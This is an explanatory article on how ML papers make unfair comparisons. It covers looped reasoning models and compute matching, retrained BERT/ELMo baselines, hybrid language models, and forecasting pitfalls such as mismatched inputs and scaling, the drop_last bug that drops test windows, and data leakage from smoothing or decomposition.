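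ARC Prize points out that nobody tuned the Transformer in this test and that HRM used more compute. Both favoured HRM, so its two modules probably contribute less than 5 points. With one round of the loop, HRM and the Transformer scored the same.

The HRM team responded to ARC Prize, but the comments ARC Prize reports are about another part of the system. When HRM solves a test puzzle, it is given an identifier for the task instead of the task's example pairs. It looks up a learned vector for that identifier, so it can only attempt tasks whose examples were in its training data. The HRM team said that giving the model the examples directly had worked well on larger datasets of this kind, but that the learned vectors did much better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize didn't test this comparison.

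Those vectors also complicate the claim that HRM is tiny. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, counted 27.3 million parameters in its network and 448.7 million in its table of task vectors, so the table holds 94% of the learned parameters. Leaving the table out of the count doesn't bias the comparison with ARC Prize's Transformer, which used the same table, but it would bias a size comparison with a language model.

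On other puzzles the loop matters even more. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) trained a Transformer with no loop, which processes each input once.

| Task | Transformer, one pass | HRM |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, two guesses | 33.5% | 40.3% |
| Sudoku | 18.3% | 50.0% |
| Maze | 8.0% | 71.1% |
| Game of Life | 8.2% | 5.0% |

A fair reading of HRM's large apparent gain over Transformers on Maze is that looped networks beat single-pass networks, and that HRM's particular hierarchy contributes little. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared one shared module with two separate ones in their own looped model, at equal parameter counts. Neither version was better overall, though the shared module did better on Maze. ARC Prize reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, which has a single network of about 7 million parameters, reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1.

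Equal training can also understate a looped baseline, because these models can get worse with more training. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a Transformer with the same kind of loop solved 34.4% of held-out Sudoku puzzles after two epochs (passes through the training data) but only 9.6% after six. A comparison at six epochs would have given it equal training, but its score would have been less than a third of what it was at two.

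### What it means to match compute

HRM and the single-pass Transformer have about the same number of parameters, but HRM uses far more compute. Each HRM refinement step runs two cycles, and each cycle applies one four-layer module twice and another once, so a step takes $2\times(2\times4+4)=24$ layer passes. Over 16 steps, HRM makes 384 layer passes. The Transformer uses each of its eight layers once, so HRM makes 48 times as many passes. Shakhvalieva and colleagues give the general ratio and say that their Transformer is a control for the loop, not a baseline with equal compute.

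For an ordinary Transformer with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens, the usual estimate of the number of arithmetic operations is

$$C\approx 6ND.$$

Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes a prediction, and computing the updates takes about twice as many operations. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $6ND$ operations, or $6rND$ if the model runs every layer $r$ times. This estimate leaves out the comparisons between pairs of tokens in attention, which take a lot of compute on long inputs.

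Take an invented 12-layer Transformer with 100 million parameters, and a looped rival that runs its layers four times. There are several ways to make the comparison "equal":

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Layer passes per token | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 12 layers | 100 million | 2 billion | 12 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Looped, 12 layers run four times | 100 million | 2 billion | 48 | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |
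| The same, with fewer tokens | 100 million | 0.5 billion | 48 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Looped, 3 layers run four times | 25 million | 2 billion | 12 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Ordinary, 48 layers | 400 million | 2 billion | 48 | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |

With equal parameters and tokens, the looped model uses four times the compute. Cutting its tokens to equalize compute leaves it with a quarter of the data, and cutting its layers leaves it with a quarter of the parameters. In the last row, the ordinary Transformer gets the extra compute instead, but its weights then need four times the memory. A paper that matches only parameters, as in the second row, can report its results accurately and still give its own model a large advantage. In *Architectures and KV Replay for Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026), for example, the looped and ordinary Transformers both have exactly 406.37 million parameters.

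Two models that use the same number of operations can take different amounts of time to run, because hardware is fast only when it can do many operations at once. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares ordinary Transformers with recurrent ones that carry information forward from token to token. At roughly equal work per token and the same billion training tokens, a recurrent model with two layers did about as well as the best ordinary model, which had sixteen. But the recurrent model needs the previous token's result before it can process the next token, while an ordinary Transformer can process all the positions in a training sequence in parallel. Someone who pays for hardware by the hour would therefore also want the measured training time.

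Memory can differ just as much between models of the same size. When a Transformer generates text, each attention layer stores vectors for the earlier tokens. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), a common memory-saving form of attention needs 128 MiB per layer at a context of 32,768 tokens. A version limited to the previous 4,096 tokens needs 16 MiB, and the recurrent layer the paper uses instead needs about 1 MiB regardless of text length.

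The right quantity to match depends on what the paper claims. If it claims that a model learns more from limited data, the baseline should get the same tokens, and more compute if that improves its results. If the claim is about compute efficiency, the baseline should get the same number of hours on the same hardware. To support a claim that an architecture is better in general, researchers can train both models at several sizes and on several amounts of data, then compare the scaling curves.

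### Older language models with older recipes

BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, owed much of its fame to its margin over two slightly older models, GPT-1 and ELMo. Its new idea was to train by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT-1 predicts each word from the words before it, and ELMo combines a left-to-right model with a right-to-left one. BERT also had more training data than either. Unlike ELMo, BERT was a Transformer whose users fine-tuned the whole network for each task.

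*On "Scientific Debt" in NLP* (Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues, 2023) retrained all three models on BERT's data with the same 110-million-parameter Transformer design. For each model and task, it fine-tuned the whole network 42 times, once for each combination of seven learning rates, two batch sizes and three seeds. The scores are averages over eight tasks from GLUE, a test of language understanding.

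| Model | Published | Retrained, 1 million steps | Retrained, 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| GPT-1 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| ELMo | 70.3 | 76.8 | not reported |
| GPT-1 in both directions, combined | – | 76.3 | 75.9 |

BERT's lead over ELMo shrank from 8.8 points to 1.2. Most of the published margin therefore came from the Transformer, the larger dataset and whole-network fine-tuning, all of which ELMo could adopt. (Since the new ELMo is itself a Transformer, the experiment tests BERT's training task and can't show how well ELMo's original recurrent network would have done.)

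The 1.2-point comparison probably favors ELMo slightly, because ELMo consists of two separately pretrained networks and so had twice BERT's parameters and pretraining compute. The GPT-1 figure also looks doubtful. GPT-1's score on one task, MNLI, is listed as 87.4, which is higher than the 86.7 of the much larger BERT Large and well above the 83.5 of two such GPT-1 models combined. If 87.4 is a misprint for something like 82.4, GPT-1's average would be 74.8, and BERT's lead would be 3.2 points instead of 2.6.

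The last column shows that a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. After 200,000 steps, a fifth of the training, BERT led GPT-1 by only 0.5 points, so a comparison that stopped there would have found almost no benefit from BERT's main idea. Nityasya and colleagues suggest that the lead was small because BERT learns from only the 15% of words it has to fill in, while GPT-1 learns from every word.

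### A hybrid model and a modern Transformer

Comparisons with current Transformers can match training and compute much more closely. Merrill and colleagues built Olmo Hybrid from Olmo 3 7B, a recent open Transformer, by replacing three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones. Because recurrent layers need more parameters, the researchers reduced the number of heads (the parallel units within a layer) from 32 to 30. The resulting hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters to Olmo 3's 6.8 billion and trains slightly faster. They trained it on up to 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same settings as Olmo 3.

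The hybrid needed 49% fewer tokens to reach Olmo 3's final accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 35% fewer to reach Olmo 3's loss on web text. At the end of pretraining, it scored 3.7 points higher than Olmo 3 on mathematics and 3.4 points higher on science questions, but 2.5 points lower on code.

The two models' training was less alike in the later stages. After a second training stage, on more selective data, the hybrid led in all five areas tested, including code. But by then Merrill and colleagues had given it more strictly filtered data than Olmo 3 7B had, and twice the batch size. They also averaged the weights of two runs, as the developers of the larger Olmo 3 32B had done. Some of the improvement may come from these training changes.

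The models were also trained differently for long texts, and there the effect can be measured. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, the headline gain at 64,000 tokens is 14.1 points, from 70.9 for the Transformer to 85.0 for the hybrid. But the hybrid used a newer method of adapting to long inputs. With the same method as the Transformer, Olmo 3, it scored 76.9, a gain of 6.0 points. Merrill and colleagues report both hybrid scores, but they don't report a score for the Transformer with the newer method, which they expected to suit the hybrid better.

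Even when a Transformer and a hybrid share a training recipe, comparing them may not isolate the effect of the recurrent layers. NVIDIA has released a Transformer and a hybrid with about 8 billion parameters each, both trained on 3.5 trillion tokens with the same reported data and hyperparameters. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) points out that they still differ in several design choices besides the recurrent layers.

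For stricter evidence, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models of each type at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured each at five data budgets. The data and optimizer settings were identical. To each architecture's 35 results they fitted the formula

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $E$ is the part that no amount of scale removes, and the other two terms shrink as parameters and data grow. At $10^{22}$ training operations, the formula predicts a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the Transformer, or about 4% lower perplexity. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.14 in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 in the Transformer's. Only when they fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 0.22 for all the architectures did a clear difference appear, in the data coefficient $B$, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for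 the Transformer.

That 12% difference explains how a small gain in loss can also be a large saving in data. To bring the data term down to the same value, the hybrid needs only

$$\left(\frac{83.7}{94.9}\right)^{1/0.22}\approx 0.57$$

times as many tokens, a saving of 43%. But at 5.9 trillion tokens, the lower coefficient reduces the loss by less than 0.02. Loss falls so slowly late in training that a slightly better model can save a great many tokens. "43% fewer tokens" and "a loss 0.02 lower" describe the same advantage, and authors will usually prefer the first.

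## Whether all models had the same inputs, horizons and test windows

Even when two models are tuned and trained equally, their MSEs are comparable only if the models received the same information and the errors are on the same scale, cover the same horizon and average over the same test windows. A difference in any of these can make one model appear better when both forecast equally well. Readers rarely notice these differences because the results table doesn't show them.

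### What each model receives

Calendar features encode the date and time of each step. They don't leak anything, since anyone can look up next Tuesday's date in advance, but not every model gets them. In the original code, iTransformer uses them, while PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer don't. Moretti and colleagues trained all four models with and without calendar features, using a 96-step window, a 96-step horizon and otherwise identical settings. These are some of the MSEs. (Solar contains the output of 137 solar power plants, recorded every 10 minutes.)

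| Model | Traffic, without | Traffic, with | Solar, without | Solar, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.383 | 0.355 | 0.225 | 0.196 |
| iTransformer | 0.444 | 0.409 | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| DLinear | 0.648 | 0.609 | 0.285 | 0.246 |
| Crossformer | 0.540 | 0.548 | 0.177 | 0.176 |

The features lowered PatchTST's error on Traffic by 7%, far more than the spread between seeds, which was 0.001 or less. They probably help because the input window is short. On Traffic, 96 hours don't reach back to the same day of the previous week, and on Solar, 96 steps cover only 16 hours. Crossformer's changes are within its noise.

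Running each model in its original form compares iTransformer with calendar features to PatchTST without them. On Solar, their errors are 0.197 and 0.225, a 12% gain for iTransformer. With the features in both models, the errors are 0.197 for iTransformer and 0.196 for PatchTST. With the features in neither, they are 0.221 and 0.225. On Traffic, the same mismatch understates PatchTST's lead over iTransformer, which is 6% in the mixed comparison and 13% or 14% in the matched ones.

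Series-specific parameters, which TimeMixer has and iTransformer doesn't, can also make a comparison unfair. Results with and without them show that this mismatch changes which model wins.

| Comparison | Electricity: TimeMixer | Electricity: iTransformer | Weather: TimeMixer | Weather: iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original designs | 0.151 | 0.154 | 0.164 | 0.170 |
| Both with series-specific parameters | 0.151 | 0.139 | 0.164 | 0.154 |
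| Both without | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.178 | 0.170 |

TimeMixer wins on both datasets when each model keeps its original design, but iTransformer wins in every matched comparison. Moretti and colleagues didn't tune the models for these runs and don't present the results as a ranking, so the results don't establish that iTransformer is better. They do show that TimeMixer's small lead in the first row is little evidence for the benefit of mixing at several time resolutions, the idea TimeMixer is known for. Readers of the TimeMixer paper would have trouble spotting the difference, because the extra parameters are in the normalization step and Moretti and colleagues had to look in the code to find them.

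DLinear can use one set of weights for all series or separate weights for each. On Weather, with the usual 96-step window, its MSE was 0.196 with shared weights and 0.161 with separate ones. In the first section's example, a new model with an MSE of 0.160 had an 18.4% gain over the often-copied DLinear figure of 0.196, but its gain over DLinear with separate weights is 0.6%. Switching to separate weights lowered the error more than the hyperparameter search by Brigato and colleagues, which reached 0.168.

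The 862 sensors in Traffic all measure the same thing, unlike the variables in Weather. Separate weights made almost no difference to DLinear on Traffic (0.647 against 0.648), and series-specific parameters made three of the four other models worse. A model with series-specific parameters also can't forecast a new series without more training. Comparing it with a model designed for unseen series puts the second model at a disadvantage.

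Moretti and colleagues also ran a matched comparison. They gave all models calendar features, added series-specific parameters to the neural models and DLinear, and tuned them. On Weather with a 336-step window, TimeMixer scored 0.147 and DLinear 0.173 at horizon 96, a 15% gain for TimeMixer. At horizon 720, the gain was only 3%.

Even the 15% doesn't show that Weather needs anything more complex than a linear model. A separate least-squares model for each series scored 0.144 and had a lower MSE than TimeMixer at all four horizons, though TimeMixer had the lower mean absolute error at all four. The matching was also less equal than it sounds, because DLinear's series-specific parameters entered as extra inputs. In a linear model, a constant extra input can only shift a series' forecasts by fixed amounts. It can't make the model respond differently to each series' past, as separate weights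 can. TimeMixer is nonlinear, so it doesn't have this limit.

With the same inputs, a plain feed-forward network did about as well as TimeMixer on all four datasets. It scored 0.129 on Electricity, the same as TimeMixer, and was within 3% of it on the other three.

A paper's baselines need the same inputs as its new model, unless the paper makes a claim only about the complete model. This usually means running the baselines again. Moretti and colleagues advise against combining new results with published ones unless the evaluation set-up is identical, for example because both come from the same independent benchmark.

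### How rescaling changes the error

On rescaled data, an error of $y-\hat y$ in the original units becomes $(y-\hat y)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the variable's standard deviation. For one variable, therefore,

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{rescaled}}=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{original}}}{\sigma^2}.$$

If one paper uses a $\sigma$ twice as large as another's, its MSE is a quarter as large for the same forecasts. Suppose a temperature forecast is always off by 3 degrees. With $\sigma=6$ the MSE is 0.25, and with $\sigma=12$ it is 0.0625. A table that put the two figures side by side would show a 75% gain.

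Smaller discrepancies can matter too. A $\sigma$ only 5% larger lowers the MSE by 9%, which is as much as many papers claim for a new architecture. Very large discrepancies are easier to notice. *Generative Pre-Trained Diffusion Paradigm for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (Yang, Dai et al., 2024) reports an MSE of 0.165 for its model, GPD, on Electricity in one table and 140,000 in another, which evidently uses the original units.

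The convention is to compute the mean and standard deviation from the training part alone, as *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) describes. Using the whole series instead gives a different $\sigma$, especially if the level of the series drifts. A training part that covers a different period also gives a different $\sigma$, and a paper's description of its split may not reveal this.

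For example, papers usually describe the ETT split as 60/20/20. In the standard version, those percentages apply only to the first 20 months of data, giving 12 months for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. With 30-day months, that is 14,400 of the 17,420 hours in ETTh1, and the last 3,020 hours go unused. Someone who applies 60/20/20 to the whole file would describe the split in the same words, but would get 10,452 training hours instead of 8,640, and therefore a different $\sigma$. The two test periods overlap by only 464 hours, or about 19 days.

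The mean absolute error (MAE) helps to detect a difference in scale. Doubling $\sigma$ divides the MSE by four but the MAE only by two, so if two papers differ only in scale, the ratio of their MSEs is the square of the ratio of their MAEs. For example, the two tuned DLinear results on ETTm2 from the section on tuning have MSEs of 0.151 and 0.289. If a larger $\sigma$ in the first study explained the whole gap, it would have to be about 38% larger, and the first study's MAE would also be lower by a factor of 1.38.

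Rescaling can't change which model wins on a single variable if both models use the same $\sigma$, but it can change which wins on an average over several variables, because each $\sigma$ determines how much its variable counts. Suppose model A has squared errors of 1 and 8 on two variables, and model B has 2 and 4. If both standard deviations are 1, model B wins, with an average of 3 against 4.5. If the second variable's standard deviation is 4, its squared errors shrink to 0.5 and 0.25, and model A wins with 0.75 against 1.125.

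### Mixed horizons and copied figures

Forecasting gets harder as the horizon grows. In the matched comparison by Moretti and colleagues, PatchTST's errors on Weather were 0.148, 0.194, 0.247 and 0.322 at horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, an average of 0.228. If a paper compared the 96-step error with an average copied from elsewhere, it would show a 35% improvement even though both figures came from the same model.

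That mistake would be obvious, but smaller versions of it are easy to make because benchmarks summarize results differently. According to Brigato and colleagues, BasicTS+ tests long-term models only at horizon 336 and reports the best result from four look-back windows. For PatchTST on Weather, the error at horizon 336 is 8% higher than the four-horizon average. Other papers average over datasets as well as horizons. The main forecasting table in *XCTFormer* (Zexer and Azencot, 2026) has a single row for the four ETT datasets, so each figure averages 16 results. None of these choices is wrong, but figures from different benchmarks shouldn't be put in the same column.

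Yang and colleagues copied one of their tables from the paper that introduced the UniTime model. The models on the left of the table were trained on several datasets together and always forecast the maximum length, and their results for shorter horizons are slices of that forecast. The models on the right were trained separately for each dataset and horizon. A double line divides the two groups, but the table marks the best result in each row across both groups.

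Slicing makes little difference to a least-squares model, since it fits the weights for each future step independently. A neural network usually uses the same layers for all the steps, so training it to forecast 720 steps fits those layers mostly to distant ones. A network trained to forecast only the next 96 steps therefore has an advantage at that horizon.

The difference in training data had an even larger effect. Averaged over four horizons on ETTm1, PatchTST's error was 0.971 when it trained on all the datasets together and 0.392 when it trained on ETTm1 alone. GPD's error was 0.505, which is 48% lower than the first figure and 29% higher than the second. The first comparison is the fair one for models that must handle several datasets at once, but the second is more relevant to someone who only wants forecasts for ETTm1.

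Another table in the same paper compares models trained on one dataset at a time. GPD's input there is 512 past steps, while FEDformer's MSE on ETTh1, 0.440, is the widely copied result from a 96-step window. The same row lists FEDformer's MAE as 0.677, which is impossible because MAE cannot exceed the square root of the MSE (0.663 here). The UniTime table gives an MAE of 0.460, so 0.677 is probably a copying error.

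Unequal input windows also affect the comparison in *SparseTSF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024). SparseTSF is a linear forecaster with fewer than 1,000 parameters that applies the same small set of weights to every hour of the day. Lin and colleagues copied their baseline figures from the first version of the paper on FITS, a 2024 model with about 10,000 parameters that works on the frequencies in a series. SparseTSF and FITS received 720 past steps, while each of the other models kept its official input length. On Traffic at horizon 96, SparseTSF had an error of 0.383 with 720 steps but 0.672 with 96. With the shorter window, it would have lost to FEDformer, which had an error of 0.573 in a later table. Ait Yahia and colleagues looked for papers that gave such small models and strong Transformers the same input window, and found only one.

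Copied figures for model size can be even less reliable. Ait Yahia and colleagues collected the parameter counts that different papers give for the same baselines. The counts for FITS on Electricity range from 462 to 133,600, a factor of 289. The papers used different horizons, but according to the official code, this explains less than a factor of two. Papers also disagree about whether a complex number counts as one parameter or two. One paper reports 4,509 parameters for SparseTSF, but the code gives 145. Small size is the main selling point of these models, so an inflated count for a baseline can make a new model look far more efficient than it is.

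### How the last test windows went missing

A bug in the *Informer* code could cause models to be scored on different test windows even when the data, split, scaling and horizon were the same. Many later projects reused the code and had the same bug. Luke Darlow of the University of Edinburgh found it, and the FITS team published a warning and a fix.

The standard split of ETTh1 has a test period of 2,880 hours. At horizon 720, each test window needs 720 future values, so there are 2,880 − 720 + 1 = 2,161 windows. A program processes them in fixed-size groups called batches. With a batch size of 32, it fills 67 batches with 2,144 windows and has 17 left over.

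If the `drop_last` option is true, the program discards an incomplete final batch. This does little harm in training, because the program normally shuffles the windows before each pass and drops different ones each time. But the Informer code also set the option to true for testing, where the windows stay in chronological order, so the 17 leftover windows were always the latest ones and never counted towards the score.

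The number of lost windows depends on the batch size and the horizon. These are the numbers for ETTh1 and ETTh2.

| Horizon | Test windows | Lost, batch of 32 | Lost, batch of 128 | Lost, batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2,785 | 1 | 97 | 225 |
| 192 | 2,689 | 1 | 1 | 129 |
| 336 | 2,545 | 17 | 113 | 241 |
| 720 | 2,161 | 17 | 113 | 113 |

If the end of the test period is unusually hard to forecast, a larger batch can lower the error without improving any forecast. Two models with different batch sizes may also be tested on different data. Yang and colleagues noticed this and say they kept the test sets in their comparisons the same length. That would be hard to guarantee for figures copied from other papers.

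The fault affected the official code for Informer, Autoformer, FEDformer, FiLM, DLinear and PatchTST. The FITS team's warning originally listed TimesNet and iTransformer too, but both turned out to test with a batch size of 1, so every batch is full and the program drops nothing.

The problem affected ETTh1 and ETTh2 most because their test periods are short and their few variables leave room in memory for large batches. The ETTm datasets have about four times as many test windows. Electricity, with 321 variables, needs smaller batches. Lin and colleagues used batches of 128 windows on Electricity and 256 on ETTh1, so they could lose at most 127 of Electricity's more than 4,500 test windows, or under 3%.

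Changing the option from true to false wasn't enough to fix the code. The testing code stacked the forecasts from all batches into one array, which only works if the batches are the same size, so a smaller final batch caused an error. The corrected code joins the batches end to end. That error may be why so many people left the option set to true.

### What the corrected results show

Lin and colleagues published results from before and after the fix. SparseTSF's MSE on ETTh2 rose at every horizon.

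| Horizon | Before the fix | After the fix | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.267 | 0.294 | 10% |
| 192 | 0.314 | 0.339 | 8% |
| 336 | 0.312 | 0.359 | 15% |
| 720 | 0.370 | 0.383 | 4% |

The old figures already looked odd because the error was slightly lower at horizon 336 than at 192. The size of the increases makes sense if the tests used batches of 256, since the lost windows would then need an average error of 0.6 to 0.84, roughly twice the error on the remaining windows. On ETTh1, SparseTSF's error rose by 7% at horizon 336 and by about 2% or less at the other horizons. On Electricity and Traffic, it never rose by more than 4%.

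An independent calculation supports the corrected figures. Ait Yahia and colleagues used least squares on ETTh2 to fit a model with SparseTSF's central restriction, which is that every hour of the day shares the same weights. They used the same look-back window and scored every test window. The model's MSE was 0.293 at horizon 96 and 0.383 at horizon 720, almost exactly the same as SparseTSF's corrected results and clearly worse than the old ones.

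The fix changed a few rankings. Lin and colleagues originally placed SparseTSF in the top two in all 16 combinations of dataset and horizon, but in the corrected table it is in the top two in only 14. On ETTh2 it drops to fourth at horizon 96, behind FITS, PatchTST and DLinear, and to third at horizon 192. It still leads at all four horizons on ETTh1, so its good performance didn't come from the fault.

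PatchTST's largest gain over DLinear on the standard datasets, on ETTh2 at horizon 720, also stays large after the fix. It falls from 37% to 34%, with corrected errors of 0.391 for PatchTST and 0.588 for DLinear. Part of that change comes from the lower learning rate the FITS team also gave DLinear on ETTh2. The fault didn't always lower errors, since PatchTST's errors on ETTm1 fell slightly at three of the four horizons after the fix.

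Mixing old and new figures is the greater danger. At horizon 336 on ETTh2, SparseTSF's old error is 13% lower than the corrected one. If a new model forecasts exactly as well as SparseTSF but its code still drops the last batch, it would therefore seem to beat the corrected SparseTSF by 13%.

### Which code still had the fault in 2026

In September 2026, Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the test code in 16 official repositories, mostly for small forecasting models. Nine kept all the test windows: those for DLinear, FITS, SparseTSF, CycleNet, TQNet, TimeBase, PhaseFormer, SegRNN and SOFTS. TSLib did too. S-Mamba still set `drop_last` to true but tested with a batch size of 1, so it dropped no windows.

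The other six repositories, which contain the code for RLinear, FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch, still dropped the last batch by default. RLinear's code dates from before the warning. Amplifier, TimeKAN and xPatch appeared at 2025 conferences, well after the fault was public knowledge, and Amplifier's repository had an update as recently as March 2026.

The xPatch developers openly kept the fault to match the published baselines, and their documentation also points to separate results without it. Matching old baselines is a reasonable aim, but it requires the same batch size as well as the same option. At horizon 336 on ETTh1, a batch size of 32 leaves out 17 windows, while a batch size of 256 leaves out 241. Rerunning the baselines on all the windows is simpler.

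The audit doesn't show how common the fault is in forecasting research. Ait Yahia and colleagues chose the repositories because they were interested in small models, and they left out their own forecaster, RAYQUAZA. They checked the current default settings, which may differ from those the developers used for their papers, and didn't measure how much fixing the fault would change each model's error. The surest way to check a particular paper for the fault is to compare the number of test windows used for each score.

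Some newer papers deal with the problem explicitly. *TFB* (2024), a benchmark that runs many forecasting methods through one pipeline, lists inconsistent evaluation among the shortcomings it was built to address. *K²VAE* (2025) states that it keeps the last test batch for all baselines, and *Aurora* (2025) warns that dropping this batch may give misleading results.

### Checking the average and the test set

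Keeping the last batch can introduce a new mistake if the program takes a plain average of the batches' mean errors, because a small final batch then gets too much weight.

The effect can be surprisingly large. At horizon 192 on ETTh1, a batch size of 128 gives 21 full batches and one batch with a single window. That window should have a weight of 1 in 2,689, but averaging the batch means gives it 1 in 22, about 122 times too much. If its error were 0.8 and the average of the others 0.314, the reported MSE would be 0.336, or 7% too high. The solution is to weight each batch by its size,

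$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{\sum_b n_b\,\mathrm{MSE}_b}{\sum_b n_b},$$

where $n_b$ is the number of windows in batch $b$. Code that joins all the forecasts before computing the error, like the FITS fix, gives the same result.

Comparing the errors reported for persistence, a trivial forecast, is a quick way to check whether papers used the same test set. Persistence involves no training, so its error on a given dataset and horizon should be identical in every paper. If it isn't, the papers must differ in their data, scaling, windows or averaging. On Exchange at horizon 96, Zeng and colleagues and Ait Yahia and colleagues both report an error of 0.081. At horizon 720, they report 0.823 and 0.810. Lost test windows could explain the difference, since the DLinear code that Zeng and colleagues released originally lost some. Whatever the cause, a 1.6% gain between those two papers at that horizon could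 come entirely from differences in the test set.

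## Whether information from the test data leaked

Comparing models on the same test windows is still unfair if one of them has already received information from those windows. This leakage can produce far larger gains than a poorly tuned baseline can. In the worst case, a model reaches zero error on a series that nobody can forecast.

### A perfect forecast of pure noise

Let $x(t)$ be a series of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. Past values don't help predict the next one, so the best forecast from past values alone is always zero, and its MSE is 1.

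Now suppose that someone smooths the series before splitting it, by averaging each value with its two neighbours:

$$y(t)=\frac{x(t-1)+x(t)+x(t+1)}{3}.$$

They then split the data chronologically and give the model the raw and smoothed values up to time $t$. The split looks correct, but $y(t)$ already contains $x(t+1)$, the value the model has to forecast. Rearranging the formula gives

$$x(t+1)=3y(t)-x(t)-x(t-1).$$

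If the last two raw values are 0.5 and −1.1 and the latest smoothed value is 0.1, the next value must be 3 × 0.1 − 0.5 + 1.1 = 0.9. A linear model can learn the three weights (3, −1 and −1) from the training data, which reduces its test error to zero.

Withholding the raw values only partly hides the answer. The covariance between $x(t+1)$ and $y(t)$ is 1/3, and so is the variance of $y(t)$, so the best linear forecast from $y(t)$ alone is $y(t)$ itself. Its error is

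$$\mathrm{MSE}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x(t+1),y(t))^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y(t))}=1-\frac{(1/3)^2}{1/3}=\frac{2}{3},$$

a gain of one third on a series with nothing to forecast. A longer smoothed history makes the leak worse, because the earlier averages help to separate $x(t+1)$ from the two older values mixed with it. With the last four smoothed values the MSE falls to 1/3, and with 96, the usual look-back window, it falls to about 0.02.

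Averaging $x(t-2)$, $x(t-1)$ and $x(t)$ instead returns the MSE to 1. A centred average also avoids the leak if the model computes it within the look-back window, as DLinear does.

The example suggests two tests for any forecasting code. One is to run the whole procedure on random noise. If the error is clearly below the variance of the noise, information has leaked. The other is to pick a forecast date, change every value after it, and rerun the preprocessing without retraining the model. The forecast made on that date should stay exactly the same.

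*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) lists smoothing, decomposition and normalization over the whole series as forms of leakage. Normalization is less serious than the other two because a mean and standard deviation computed on the whole series leak only two numbers per variable, which can reveal a drift in the level but not the next hour's value. Smoothing and decomposition can leak different information about future values at every time step.

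### Decomposing the series before splitting it

Many hybrid forecasters break a series into several components, from fast fluctuations to slow ones, then pass the components to a neural network. Empirical mode decomposition (EMD) draws one smooth curve through the local peaks and another through the troughs, subtracts their average, and repeats. Between two peaks, the upper curve depends on both, including the later one, which hasn't happened yet. Variational mode decomposition (VMD) fits all the components to the series together, each in a narrow frequency band. Wavelet methods compare the series with short waves of different lengths, which usually extend before and after each time step.

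If researchers decompose the whole series before splitting it, the components have the same fault as the smoothed noise. This practice is common. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 works that decompose all the available data once and then divide the components into training and test parts. More recently, *Quadratic decomposition based TCN-Transformer for time series prediction of micro-seismic signals* describes decomposing the signals and then organizing the results into training, validation and test sets. It credits the decomposition with helping the model capture the signal's behaviour over time, but because the split came afterwards, some or all of the benefit may come from future values.

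*Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction* (Jiang, Wu and Chen, 2024) measured how much of the benefit of decomposition remains when the components at test time are computed only from past data. It used six series, including wave height, wind speed and humidity, and forecast one step ahead from the previous 12. The MSEs below are for hourly wind speed, averaged over five runs. LSTM is a recurrent network, and singular spectrum analysis (SSA) is another decomposition method, which builds components from patterns that recur throughout the series.

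| Model and decomposition | Without decomposition | Whole series decomposed | Past values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, EMD | 1.543 | 0.326 | 1.979 |
| LSTM, wavelets | 1.543 | 0.131 | 1.800 |
| LSTM, SSA | 1.543 | 0.004 | 1.825 |
| Feed-forward network, EMD | 1.573 | 0.371 | 2.038 |
| Transformer, EMD | 1.570 | 0.368 | 2.106 |

Adding leaked SSA components cut the LSTM's error by 99.7%, to an MSE of 0.004. That is a typical error of about 0.06 metres per second when forecasting wind speed an hour ahead. With components computed from past values only, the same hybrid did 18% worse than the plain LSTM. All five past-only hybrids also did worse than persistence, which had an MSE of 1.663.

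SSA probably leaks so much because each of its components is close to a weighted average of values before and after a time step, so a network can solve for the next value much as in the noise example. When Jiang and colleagues added the EMD components one at a time, the fastest one produced most of the false improvement, which makes sense because the next value affects the fast fluctuations much more than the slow trend.

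The experiment shows that the gains from leakage are false, but it is weaker evidence that decomposition is useless. According to their equations, Jiang and colleagues decomposed the training part once, as a whole. The training components therefore still contained information from later training values, and the models could learn to rely on information that was missing at test time. That mismatch may explain why the past-only hybrids did worse than models with no decomposition. *Implementing a new fully stepwise decomposition-based sampling technique* (2023) kept future data out by decomposing step by step, and its hybrids forecast water levels better than plain XGBoost at two of three stations. Plain XGBoost did better at the third, where the level changed often and by large amounts.

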